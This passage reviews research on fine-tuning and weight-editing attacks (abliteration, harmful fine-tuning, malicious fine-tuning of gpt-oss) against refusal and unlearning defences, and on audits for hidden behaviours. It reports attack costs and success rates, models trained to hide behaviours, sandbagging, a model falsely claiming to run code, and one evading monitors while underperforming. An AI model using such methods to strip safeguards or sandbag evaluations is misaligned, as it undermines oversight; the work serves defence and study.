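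One study tested TAR and a newer defence called SEAM, both applied to refusal. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the model so that the weight changes that would make harmful answers more probable run in the opposite direction to those that would improve harmless ones. Fine-tuning the model to be harmful should therefore make it worse at everything else.

Kuo and colleagues attacked the defended models without training them further. They either removed a direction associated with refusal from the weights (abliteration) or wrote the start of the model's reply. On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised compliance from 2% to 73% in an 8-billion-parameter SEAM model, from 5% to 26% in a TAR model, and from 13% to 85% in an undefended model.

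These rates favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of abliteration on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. When they chose a single variant in advance using separate requests, SEAM complied 58% of the time and TAR 6%. The paper also gives conflicting figures for TAR on another test, 33% and 77%. The evidence against SEAM is therefore much stronger than that against TAR. Kuo and colleagues trained both defended models themselves, and the attacks they simulated when training TAR lasted only 4 to 16 steps, so the results may not apply to the versions the developers released.

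The results for SEAM show that a defence can make it hard to train a model towards harmful answers without removing any of the knowledge the model needs to write them. SEAM protects refusals, so its developers had no reason to remove that knowledge. But an unlearning method could produce the same result without anyone intending it.

### Models that never learned the material

A developer can filter knowledge out of the pretraining data instead of removing it from the model later. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, did this for knowledge related to biological threats, with the aim of building tamper-resistant safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, who share an author with the study, the filtering had several stages and used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. It also discarded many harmless documents.

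The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for much longer than unlearned models usually do. Casper and colleagues count them among the models that resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and the study's attacks ran for up to 10,000 steps. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that a 10,000-step attack would cost about $200. At the same price per step, the 500 steps that TAR's developers now claim it can withstand would cost about $10, although the price also depends on the model and the batch size.

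So even the more durable defence takes little compute to attack once someone has suitable training data. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether finding those data would be a serious obstacle. According to the forum post, nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes with model size. Each fine-tuning step takes more compute on a larger model, but a larger model might also need fewer steps to learn the missing material.

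An attacker can also supply the knowledge in the prompt, without training the model. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper with the answer. That matters because many language models can now search the web. Some unlearning methods, such as circuit breaking, prevented the filtered models from using such texts, but fine-tuning could undo that protection.

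Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce lasting ignorance of a whole scientific field, but works less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. A narrow topic is probably easier to reconstruct from related material that remains in the data. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but developers publish too little about their filters to explain why the results differ.

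Despite these limits, filtered models can serve as the control that most attacks on unlearned language models lack, as the retrained image classifiers did for Siddiqui and colleagues. If a filtered model still lacks the knowledge after thousands of training steps on hazardous text, a similar model that regains it after one step, or after training on ten harmless papers, almost certainly still had it before fine-tuning.

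### From resistance to absence

The reverse inference, that a capability is absent because training fails to restore it, is much weaker. If a model needs far more training to learn a task than a similar model that never had the capability, something other than a missing capability is slowing the training.

The representation-noising experiment included a randomly initialised model as a control. Although this model had no knowledge before the attack, its harmfulness score reached at least 0.82 after training on 10,000 examples, while the defended model reached at most 0.13 after training on the same examples. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain the defended model's lower score. Rosati and colleagues suggest that the control may have scored well just by repeating phrases from its training data, but the defended model could have done the same. The defence had apparently made the model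 hard to train on this kind of text, at least when the examples came in the original order.

Something similar happened with TAR. During one 1,000-step attack, the model's loss on hazardous biology text never fell below 7, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of at most about 1 in 1,100. A model with no knowledge of biology could do far better, because much of a biology paper consists of common words and predictable grammar. For about the first 200 steps, TAR's predictions were spread almost evenly across all possible tokens, as its training had rewarded. The attacked model had stopped predicting text properly, so its failure on biology questions can't show that it had forgotten biology.

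Tamirisa and colleagues report a related problem with TAR. Whenever it kept accuracy on hazardous questions low through an attack, accuracy on ordinary questions was also low afterwards. They consider this acceptable because the attacker is the one who needs a working model, which is reasonable if TAR is used as a safeguard. But an evaluator cannot tell from a broken model whether the capability was still there, and another attacker may find a way to train the model without breaking it.

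*TamperTest*, a framework for comparing defences, measures both safety and general ability throughout the attack. Measuring general ability only beforehand would miss any damage the attack causes, and measuring it only at the end wouldn't show when the damage occurred. If both safety and general ability collapse in the first few steps, the training has probably become unstable. An evaluator could then lengthen the warm-up or lower the learning rate before concluding anything about the model's knowledge.

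Even a model that keeps working may resist only the attacks its developers anticipated. Earlier versions of TAR failed against an attacker who trained first on harmless text and then on hazardous biology, which raised accuracy to 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulated ones, and accuracy after the full attack fell to 29.7%. Average accuracy over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%, so some of the benefit extended to other attacks. But LoRA and a longer warm-up still brought the knowledge back, so the change had probably not removed it. Kuo and colleagues similarly reduced the success of abliteration by including it in a model's training, but this doesn't show how the model would respond to an untested attack.

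Failing to restore the capability by training on unrelated data is just as inconclusive. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their TAR model on economics texts, its economics score rose by 5 points, which showed it could still learn, but its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Training on biology papers from the retain set, at ten times the learning rate, largely restored its WMDP-Bio accuracy, so the economics result did not show that the model lacked knowledge of hazardous biology.

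Resistance to fine-tuning would be better evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge if the model stayed fluent during the attack, gained nothing from training on unrelated data under a wide range of settings, and learned the hazardous material about as slowly as a filtered model of the same size. Changes in the weights might add some support, since distance from the original weights predicted resistance in image classifiers. None of the defences above has passed all of these tests. The main evidence that a filtered model lacks the knowledge is what its developers know about its training data. Its resistance to fine-tuning mainly helps check whether the filter missed anything.

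## Fine-tuning as an audit of released models

Auditors often do not know whether a released model has hidden capabilities or tendencies. Researchers have fine-tuned released models to find unwanted tendencies that ordinary testing missed, and to estimate how dangerous a model could become if an attacker trained it.

### Training a random fraction of the parameters

Auditors mostly look for bad behaviour by prompting, so they can miss behaviour that appears only in circumstances they didn't think of. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a way to detect a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and trains the model on them, but updates only a random fraction p of the LoRA parameters. Training normally lasts 100 steps. At regular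 intervals, a judge model scores the model's answers to new prompts for how strongly they show the behaviour. The result is a ratio:

recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction p / score after training all the parameters

Kane and colleagues expect the ratio to be higher if the model already had the behaviour. Dividing by the score from full training adjusts for behaviours that are hard to learn under any conditions. But some behaviours are easier to learn with few parameters, so the ratio means little by itself. The auditor has to compare it with the ratio for control models, which should not have the behaviour, or control behaviours, which the audited model should not have.

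The method borrows from experiments in which Donoway and colleagues brought out abilities by training very few parameters, but it looks for tendencies instead. For example, almost any chat model can flatter a user when told to, but the auditor wants to know whether the model is inclined to do so unprompted.

### Behaviours that researchers had planted

The first tests used five model organisms made from Qwen3-8B. Each misbehaved in one way, but only if its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) said that nobody would review its replies. One ignored obvious dangers in a user's plans, and another left long tasks unfinished. For each organism, Kane and colleagues also trained a control to behave well under any system prompt.

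For the audit, Kane and colleagues used 450 examples of each behaviour, without the system prompt that triggered it. When they trained 5% of the parameters, every model organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when they trained 3% to 10% of the parameters, but for unfinished tasks it was largest at 10% to 50%.

An auditor without a control model can instead compare how well the model learns different behaviours. Kane and colleagues trained each of the five model organisms on all five behaviours. In four of them, training 5% of the parameters on the model's own behaviour worked nearly as well as training all of them, while training on the other behaviours did not. The exception was again the model that left tasks unfinished. None of the five learned that behaviour well at 5%, so an auditor who tried only that fraction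 could easily have missed it.

Kane and colleagues also report that ten prompting attacks could not distinguish the model organisms from their controls. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning is better than prompting. Most of the attacks asked a model to explain its own bad behaviour, and some supplied the start of the confession. The judge counted an attack as successful if the model acknowledged or described the behaviour. A model without the behaviour can easily continue a confession it is given, so the results show only that such confessions are uninformative. A prompting audit that varied the system prompt might have triggered the behaviour itself.

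The next test used AuditBench, a set of models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and then trained not to disclose them. Kane and colleagues made the task harder by using 200 examples of a related behaviour instead of the hidden one. For instance, one model's hidden behaviour was expressing scepticism about specific AI laws, and its auditing data contained examples of dismissing safety reviews and urging rapid deployment. All seven models they tested learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B, the model they were based on. The difference was clearest at 10% to 20% of the parameters.

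These seven models were the easier cases. Kane and colleagues screened 13 AuditBench models using preregistered criteria, and kept only those that showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B. The six they dropped included models that flatter users, promote themselves or subtly favour one country's interests, and auditors most need help with subtle behaviours like these. The control was also imperfect, since Qwen3-14B had not gone through the extra training that produced the AuditBench models. A version with a different planted behaviour would have been a fairer comparison.

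### Two behaviours that nobody planted

The most relevant results for an auditor come from two ordinary open-weight models. Earlier research had found that Google's Gemma3-27b-it writes increasingly distressed replies over several turns when it fails at a task. An automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it cannot run any. The same search failed in about a million attempts to make the Qwen model lash out at the user, and in about 920,000 attempts to make it recommend hard drugs.

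Kane and colleagues trained each model on its known behaviour and on two control behaviours. The judge's scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Behaviour | Score before training | Recovered elicitability at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27b-it | Distressed replies | 15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Answering English questions in Greek | 0 | 0.00 |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Mentioning birds in almost every sentence | 0 | 0.00 |
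| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Falsely claiming to have run code | At most 1 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Lashing out in anger | At most 1 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Recommending hard drugs | At most 1 | 0.00 |

The Gemma figure exaggerates the effect of training because the ratio does not subtract the starting score. Gemma scored 15 before training, 35 after training 5% of the parameters and 39 after training all of them, so the ratio would have been 15/39, or 0.38, even if training 5% of the parameters had no effect. Subtracting the starting score from both terms gives (35 − 15) / (39 − 15), or 0.83. The score under full training peaked at 61 after 20 steps before falling, and replacing 39 with that peak gives 0.43. Both adjusted figures are still far above the zeros for Greek and birds.

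Gemma also differed from two control models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which could not reach their full-training level of distress when Kane and colleagues trained 25% of the parameters or less. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of Gemma's parameters that needed training, with 15% to 25% in the comparison with other models and 5% in the comparison with other behaviours.

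The Qwen result is easier to interpret in one respect, because the model showed almost none of the behaviour beforehand and an independent search had already established which behaviour to expect. But the comparison has no control model. A false claim to have run code resembles an ordinary helpful answer, while developers train chat models hard against abuse and against recommending drugs. Any model might therefore learn to make the false claim first, whether or not it already had the tendency. Running the same three data sets on a model that never makes up code results would test this.

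### Why training everything hides the difference

Training all the parameters teaches the behaviour even to models that never had it, so both kinds of model score high. Training too few parameters teaches it to neither kind. The two kinds score differently only when training is enough to strengthen an existing tendency but not to create a new one. Kane and colleagues observed that models without a behaviour need more steps or more trainable parameters to learn it, but they didn't test why.

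Limited adapter capacity is an unlikely explanation. Even 5% of a rank-16 LoRA adapter for a single large matrix is several thousand parameters, and the adapters in these experiments covered seven matrices in every layer. A habit like mentioning birds should need far fewer parameters than that.

More plausibly, training fewer parameters slows learning. Each step can then change the model's output less, so 100 steps take it only part of the way to a behaviour it never showed, but may be enough to reach one it already tended towards. If so, the auditor might get the same result by training all the parameters at a lower learning rate or for fewer steps. Comparing the two approaches would show whether it matters that only a random fraction is trained. Either way, an auditor would have to try several amounts of training and run the controls at each, because the most informative amount varied between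 behaviours.

Kane and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still far from practical use. They have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit or established how often it raises false alarms or misses a real behaviour. An auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour to write examples of it. Even a correct finding doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, so it is hard to judge how often users would encounter it.

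### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Kane and colleagues limited training so that it would teach a model as little as possible, but a developer about to publish a model's weights has to worry that attackers will be able to teach it whatever they like. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They describe this "malicious fine-tuning", which was much larger than a few-shot attack, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

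The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on hard science questions.

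Wallace and colleagues then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. They taught the biology version to use a web browser and trained it on several public and internal sets of biology questions, including WMDP. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because this was the skill where gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts. They trained the hacking version on 264 competition challenges, with access to a terminal and a browser.

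The biology version improved on many tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0 because it always refused, while the trained version scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. It fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols, despite training aimed at that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

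According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. Neither would have helped much with hacking, since gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests and browsing rarely helped it solve them. The version fine-tuned for hacking did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error, and no version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The hacking version failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches.

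Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning of gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions to hacking challenges, which didn't help either. A single good demonstration had often been enough to recover the hidden skill in password-locked models, so this result suggests that gpt-oss lacked much of the skill rather than merely failing to show it. Repeated attempts might still help, as the researchers estimated from a fitted curve that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each.

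### How the results informed the release

Under OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" capability level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either subject, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues state that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

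Wallace and colleagues also considered how much the release would add to the risk from models already available. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest of the open models, but the others had received neither malicious fine-tuning nor the same tools, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The researchers warn, however, that small additions can accumulate, and a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

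The evidence could understate how dangerous a fine-tuned model can become. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and further pretraining on biology might add knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's pretraining data. Yet gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, so an attacker may gain little by restoring the text.

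Outside experts reviewed the method before the release. One was METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and counts eight as implemented, including five of the six it considered most urgent. The sixth was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model was to the thresholds.

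### What developers disclose about fine-tuning

OpenAI has also used this kind of training on models whose weights it has not released. Its gpt-oss model card mentions a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent trained to comply with unsafe requests, and reviewers saw results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell how much effort went into such tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological testing and found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the items that all of them covered less well. If a report omits whether the developer removed refusals or trained the model on the task, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation.

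### What a failed attempt allows a developer to conclude

Developers who call a model safe because it did badly on a test are treating a lower bound on its ability as an upper bound, or close to one, which requires further assumptions. The Redwood Research blog post *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what they would have to show.

It distinguishes two ways a model could prove more dangerous in use than in testing. People might modify or prompt the model more skilfully than the evaluators did, or the model might perform better in real use than in the evaluation, for instance because it sandbagged the evaluation.

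The worst-case study of gpt-oss concerns misuse by people, so its argument depends on how the evaluators' labour and skill compare with those of likely attackers. OpenAI's researchers, using the company's own training methods, were probably better at this fine-tuning than most criminals would be. But the comparison holds only for a limited time, because methods improve and no team of evaluators can stand in for everyone who will ever work on machine learning. A company that keeps its weights secure can repeat its tests as methods advance and restrict the model if the results get worse. OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights of gpt-oss, so its 2025 result becomes weaker evidence as attackers gain better methods.

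The other danger, that the model itself held back, needs a different argument, such as showing that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests looking for scores that fall below the trend from earlier models, or for a model that fails easy problems while solving harder ones. Redwood also judged that models at the time of its post could barely reason about sandbagging, let alone do it reliably. That assumption is now harder to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors catching it. Because OpenAI set the model up to do this, the result doesn't show that the model tends to sandbag on its own. Still, the company concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

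The other option is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. If it still does badly, the developer can infer that it would also do badly in use, provided three things are true:

- If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
- The training signal penalises underperformance.
- Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

The last of these should hold after only a few examples, because "stop underperforming" is a simple rule like "stop refusing", which models learn from very little data. The experiments with password-locked models mostly support this for tasks with long answers.

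The assumption about training and test tasks can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer trains on five dangerous tasks and tests on another five. If a model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training may never have penalised the model for underperforming. One sandbagging model in the UK auditing game behaved similarly. It hid only its hacking ability, and training on other tasks did not reveal that ability.

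The training signal is the weakest part of the audit for a very capable model. Supervised fine-tuning penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as what the model could do in use, and earlier experiments showed how far weak demonstrations can fall short. Evaluators can compensate for a while by giving people more time, such as a week to prepare an answer that a model would produce in five minutes. This stops working once the model can do things that no available person can demonstrate.

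This can happen before a model surpasses people overall, because its best strategy may not be a human one. Redwood Research gives the example of AI agents that ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did when working on machine-learning research problems. Training such an agent to imitate the experts could make it worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it only helps if the graders can recognise the model's best work.

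Training may also fail to remove underperformance even when the training signal penalises it. Good demonstrations are expensive, so evaluators may have only a handful, which may not be enough for a complicated task. If a model underperforms on only a small share of the training tasks, correcting this barely lowers the average loss, so the underperformance may persist. Evaluators might be unable to train some abilities at all. For example, a model might learn well from a month of experience because it had generalised from shorter periods, even though nobody could practically train it over a whole month. A model might also resist the training.

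Developers can test these assumptions on password-locked models. If fine-tuning recovers the hidden abilities, a later failure to elicit an ability from the real model is more informative, especially if the method has worked against several ways of hiding abilities. But these tests can only include abilities that developers already know how to elicit, so they don't show whether the method would work on abilities that nobody has yet elicited from any model.

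## The attack budgets side by side

Whether fine-tuning restored an ability or failed to, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much training was used. The studies in the table used from one demonstration to tens of thousands of examples. Most ran several attacks, and each row describes one of them. "Not stated" marks figures that a study does not give, and a dash marks any other gap. "Compliance" means willingness to answer harmful requests.

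| Study and year | Model | Suppressed | Training data | Examples | Steps | Weights trained | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Compliance | Harmful answers | 10 | 5 | All | – | Harmful replies 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Eight open models | Compliance | Harmful answers | 100 | 15–25 | All | Under 1 GPU-hour | Questions answered 0–25.5% → 98.0–99.5% |
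| Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Compliance | Harmful answers | 100 | – | – | Under $2 | Harmful replies 2.7% → 87.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Compliance | Harmful answers | Not stated | – | LoRA | Under $200 | Refusals 95% → 0.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | Compliance | Harmful answers | 340 | – | – | Under $245 | Harmful replies 6.8% → 94.9% |
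| Xie and colleagues, 2025 | Ten models | Compliance | Harmless answers | 10 | – | – | – | Can be enough for compliance |
| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Compliance | Harmful answers | 64 | – | LoRA | – | Harmfulness score 0.86 |
| Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024 | Password-locked 7B models | Coding, mathematics | Correct solutions | 1 | 256–1,024 | All | About 1 GPU-hour | Often most of the hidden performance |
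| Taylor and colleagues, 2025 | Locked Llama-3.3-70B | Various skills | A correct solution | 1 | – | – | – | Scores rose in every sandbagging model |
| Le and colleagues, 2026 | Eleven locked models | Science knowledge | – | Not stated | Not stated | – | – | 90–103% recovered |
| Niyigaba and colleagues, 2026 | Two locked Mistral-7B models | Multiple-choice knowledge | Correct options | Not stated | Not stated | LoRA | – | 39.2% and 21.5% correct |
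| Lynch and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harry Potter | Excerpts from the novels | 8,000 sentences | – | – | – | Near the original score |
| Łucki and colleagues, 2024 | Zephyr-7B with RMU | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology papers | 10 | – | LoRA | – | WMDP-Bio 29.9% → 61.6% |
| Deeb and Roger, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Facts from pretraining | Other unlearned facts | 628 | – | – | – | Recovery rate at least 88% |
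| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | Phi-1.5 | Invented book titles | Other titles by the same authors | – | 30 | LoRA | – | A missing title in 40% of cases |
| Che and colleagues, 2025 | Unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology papers | 64 | 1 | All | – | Over 25 points regained for six of eight methods |
| McKinney and colleagues, 2026 | Zephyr-7B with RMU or ELM | Hazardous biology | Wikipedia | 1,600 with repeats | 200 | All | – | Original score |
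| Yoon and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-2 | Invented authors' names | Same questions, other authors | – | A few | – | – | Names returned |
| Jain and colleagues, 2024 | Small transformers | Counting a letter | The same task | – | 100–3,000 | – | – | Perfect accuracy |
| Lo and colleagues, 2024 | DistilBERT | Finding place names | The original training data | About 15,000 | – | – | – | F1 0.034 → 0.915 |
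| Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-18 | Labels of 500 images | The other training images | 49,500 | – | – | – | About 50% → nearly 100% |
| Donoway and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary pretrained models | Nothing | The task itself | – | – | 10–100 numbers | – | Up to 50% of the gap closed |
| Rosati and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7b-Chat with representation noising | Compliance | Harmful answers | 10,000 | – | – | – | Harmfulness 0.05 → 0.12–0.13 |
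| Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | Hazardous biology | Mostly biology text | – | Mostly 500 | – | – | WMDP-Bio 28.1% → 35.2% on average |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | The same, earlier version | Hazardous biology | Biology text | Up to 64,000 with repeats | 1,000 | – | – | Over 60% in the best runs |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | Models with filtered pretraining | Biology they never learned | Hazardous biology | – | Up to 10,000 | – | About $200 (outside estimate) | Resisted thousands of steps |
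| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Compliance | Biology questions, hacking challenges | – | – | – | – | Below OpenAI's "High" level |
| Kane and colleagues, 2026 | Seven AuditBench models | Hidden habits | Related habits | 200 | 100 | 10–20% of LoRA | – | Learned faster than a control |

The rows for models built to resist mix results from their developers with results from other groups, and the two often disagree.

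### What "few-shot" leaves out

"Few-shot" refers only to the number of examples, which is a poor guide to how far training moves the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on one demonstration for at least 256 steps, while Che and colleagues trained on 64 texts in a single step. But the longer run used a much smaller learning rate, 0.0000015, with Lion, a training algorithm that moves every weight by about the learning rate at each step. Over 256 steps, a weight could move by at most about 0.00038. The single step by Che and colleagues had a learning rate of 0.00005. If they used Adam, the most common algorithm, that step moved most weights by about 0.00005. The longer run had 256 times as many steps but could move a weight only about eight times as far.

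In the password-lock experiments, multiple-choice questions needed many more demonstrations than written answers. Their short answers are still a good explanation, but a lower learning rate and longer runs may account for part of the difference. For MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues used one-tenth the learning rate of the other tasks, which made each update smaller. Runs with 512 demonstrations could also last for up to 2,048 examples counting repeats, twice the limit for runs with fewer than 256 demonstrations.

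Training fewer parameters limits how much a model can learn, but it doesn't shorten training proportionally, because the text still passes through the whole model. Percentages of parameters can also be ambiguous. In their abstract, Kane and colleagues describe their fractions as shares of the LoRA parameters, but when reporting the experiments on planted behaviours, they describe them as shares of the total parameters. Five percent of all the weights in Qwen3-8B would be about 400 million, more than an ordinary LoRA adapter for that model contains.

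The number of examples also doesn't measure how much of the answer they contain. Some of the Harry Potter excerpts directly answered the test prompts, whereas Deeb and Roger's training facts gave no help with the test facts, and Wikipedia articles are even further from hazardous biology. An attack that needs 1,600 encyclopaedia articles may therefore be better evidence that the knowledge survived than one that needs ten passages from the forget set.

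Finally, the reported run is often the best of many. Hossain and colleagues chose their 64-example result on Qwen3-32B from 30 trials, and Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates. Kane and colleagues did 993 runs in their experiments on planted behaviours, each taking between 14 and 89 minutes on one processor, for a total of 291 hours. Many of these runs compared different models and behaviours, so an auditor of one model would need fewer.

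### One unit for different runs

Counting every time a model trains on an example, including repeats, makes it easier to compare runs. Each such use is a presentation, and

presentations = examples × epochs = steps × batch size

One of the attacks by Che and colleagues used 64 examples of at most 512 tokens for two epochs:

64 × 2 = 128 presentations

128 × 512 = 65,536 tokens at most

McKinney and colleagues trained for 200 steps in batches of 8, which is 1,600 examples, counting repeats. With the same limit of 512 tokens per example, that would be at most 819,200 tokens.

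The largest run in the table with a known number of presentations is the attack on image classifiers, at 495,000. That is about 3,900 times the first run and 309 times the second, although an image and a page of text are different amounts of data. Among the attacks on language models, the largest known total is 64,000 presentations, from the 1,000-step attacks on TAR in batches of 64. This is 500 times the first run and 40 times the second. The attacks on filtered models ran for up to 10,000 steps and may have been larger, depending on the batch size.

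The 1,000-step attack took only 62.5 times as many steps as the first run, which took 16, and five times as many as the second. Both ratios are one-eighth of the earlier ones because the 1,000-step attack used batches eight times as large.

### What a survey of the field records

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on refusal training, and its latest version includes work from February 2026. Its table of 23 attacks lists each attack's data set, fine-tuning method and date, but has no columns for examples, steps or cost. Only two entries include a number of examples, 100 for Yang and colleagues and 5,000 for an attack called NOICE.

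Some of the figures missing from the survey's table appear in the original papers. Qi and colleagues reported using ten examples, and Zhan and colleagues reported using 340. The table's entries for the training method also need checking. The survey lists Wallace and colleagues' gpt-oss study as supervised fine-tuning of all the weights, although the study relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The claim that Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained all the weights also comes from the survey.

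Much of this literature measures the attack by the percentage of harmful examples in the data that a customer uploads to a fine-tuning service. The attack budget also depends on the size of the data set and the number of epochs. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for 20 epochs. If 10% of those examples were harmful, the model would be trained on 100 harmful examples 20 times each, or 2,000 presentations. A data set ten times as large, with the same percentage and number of epochs, would give 20,000.

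The survey also assumes that the customer chooses the data but not the learning rate or the number of steps. That customer couldn't run an attack that depends on trying 30 combinations of settings, though anyone with the weights could. Prices from 2023 may also be out of date, because Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google have since begun to filter the data customers upload.

Even complete budgets would be hard to compare, because papers measure harm differently. Huang and colleagues tried to work out which defences are best against which attacks, but declined to draw a firm conclusion because many defences had been tested against only one kind of attack, and the papers used different data even for the same kind.

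### The cost of recovery and the cost of first learning

A more useful comparison is between restoring an ability and teaching it to a similar model that never had it:

cost ratio = training needed to restore the ability / training needed to teach it

Both models should train on the same data until they reach the same score, with the training settings tuned separately for each. If the ratio is far below 1, the suppressed model probably kept much of what the ability requires. If it is close to 1, the attacker needed about as much training as someone starting from nothing. A ratio above 1 suggests that a defence is obstructing training, as in Rosati and colleagues' comparison with a randomly initialised model.

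Jain and colleagues' experiments allow the most direct comparison of relearning with first learning. Their comparison model needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, while models that had once had this ability needed between 100 and about 3,000, a ratio of 0.02 to 0.67. Lo and colleagues retrained their DistilBERT model for two epochs, compared with three for first learning. That ratio is also about two-thirds, though the model did not quite reach its original score.

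The ratio can also compare bits of information or trained parameters instead of steps. For bits, the multiplication experiment in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* gives a ratio of 0.01 to 0.1. For parameters, Kane and colleagues found that training 5% of the adapter made Gemma express distress about as strongly as training all of it did, while getting it to answer in Greek or mention birds required training at least 25%. That would be a ratio of at most 0.2, but it compares different behaviours in one model rather than the same behaviour in two models.

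Hu et al. and Siddiqui et al. both included control models, but no amount of training on data without the answers would have taught those models the missing titles or labels. Their results therefore don't give a finite ratio of attack budgets, and experiments like these can't show how much work the surviving information saved the attacker.

None of the studies of hazardous knowledge in the table used matched models to measure both how much training it takes to recover unlearned knowledge and how much it takes to learn it for the first time. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues provide the closest estimate of the second amount. If an unlearned model recovers in 16 steps and a filtered one needs more than 1,000, the ratio of recovery to first learning is below 0.016. But this combines experiments with different models, data and batch sizes, so it is only a rough guess. A proper test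 would start with two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data had been filtered. Researchers would unlearn the material from the unfiltered model, then give both models the same training on hazardous text and measure how long each took to reach a given score.

### Why a larger budget finds more but proves less

How strongly a high score supports the claim that a model kept an ability depends on two probabilities:

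P(high score | the model kept the ability) / P(high score | the model never had it)

When the training data contain the answers, more training raises both probabilities towards 1, so the ratio also approaches 1 and the score no longer shows which kind of model the attacker started with. This happened in Jain and colleagues' story experiment, where the control was well behind after 30 steps but caught up by 3,000, and in Kane and colleagues' experiments when they trained too many parameters.

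This reasoning doesn't apply when the training data lack the answers, so the attack on image classifiers is still strong evidence even though it has the largest known number of presentations in the table. An attack with a very small budget can also be weak evidence if the data contain the answer, as they did in the tic-tac-toe demonstration from the UK auditing game.

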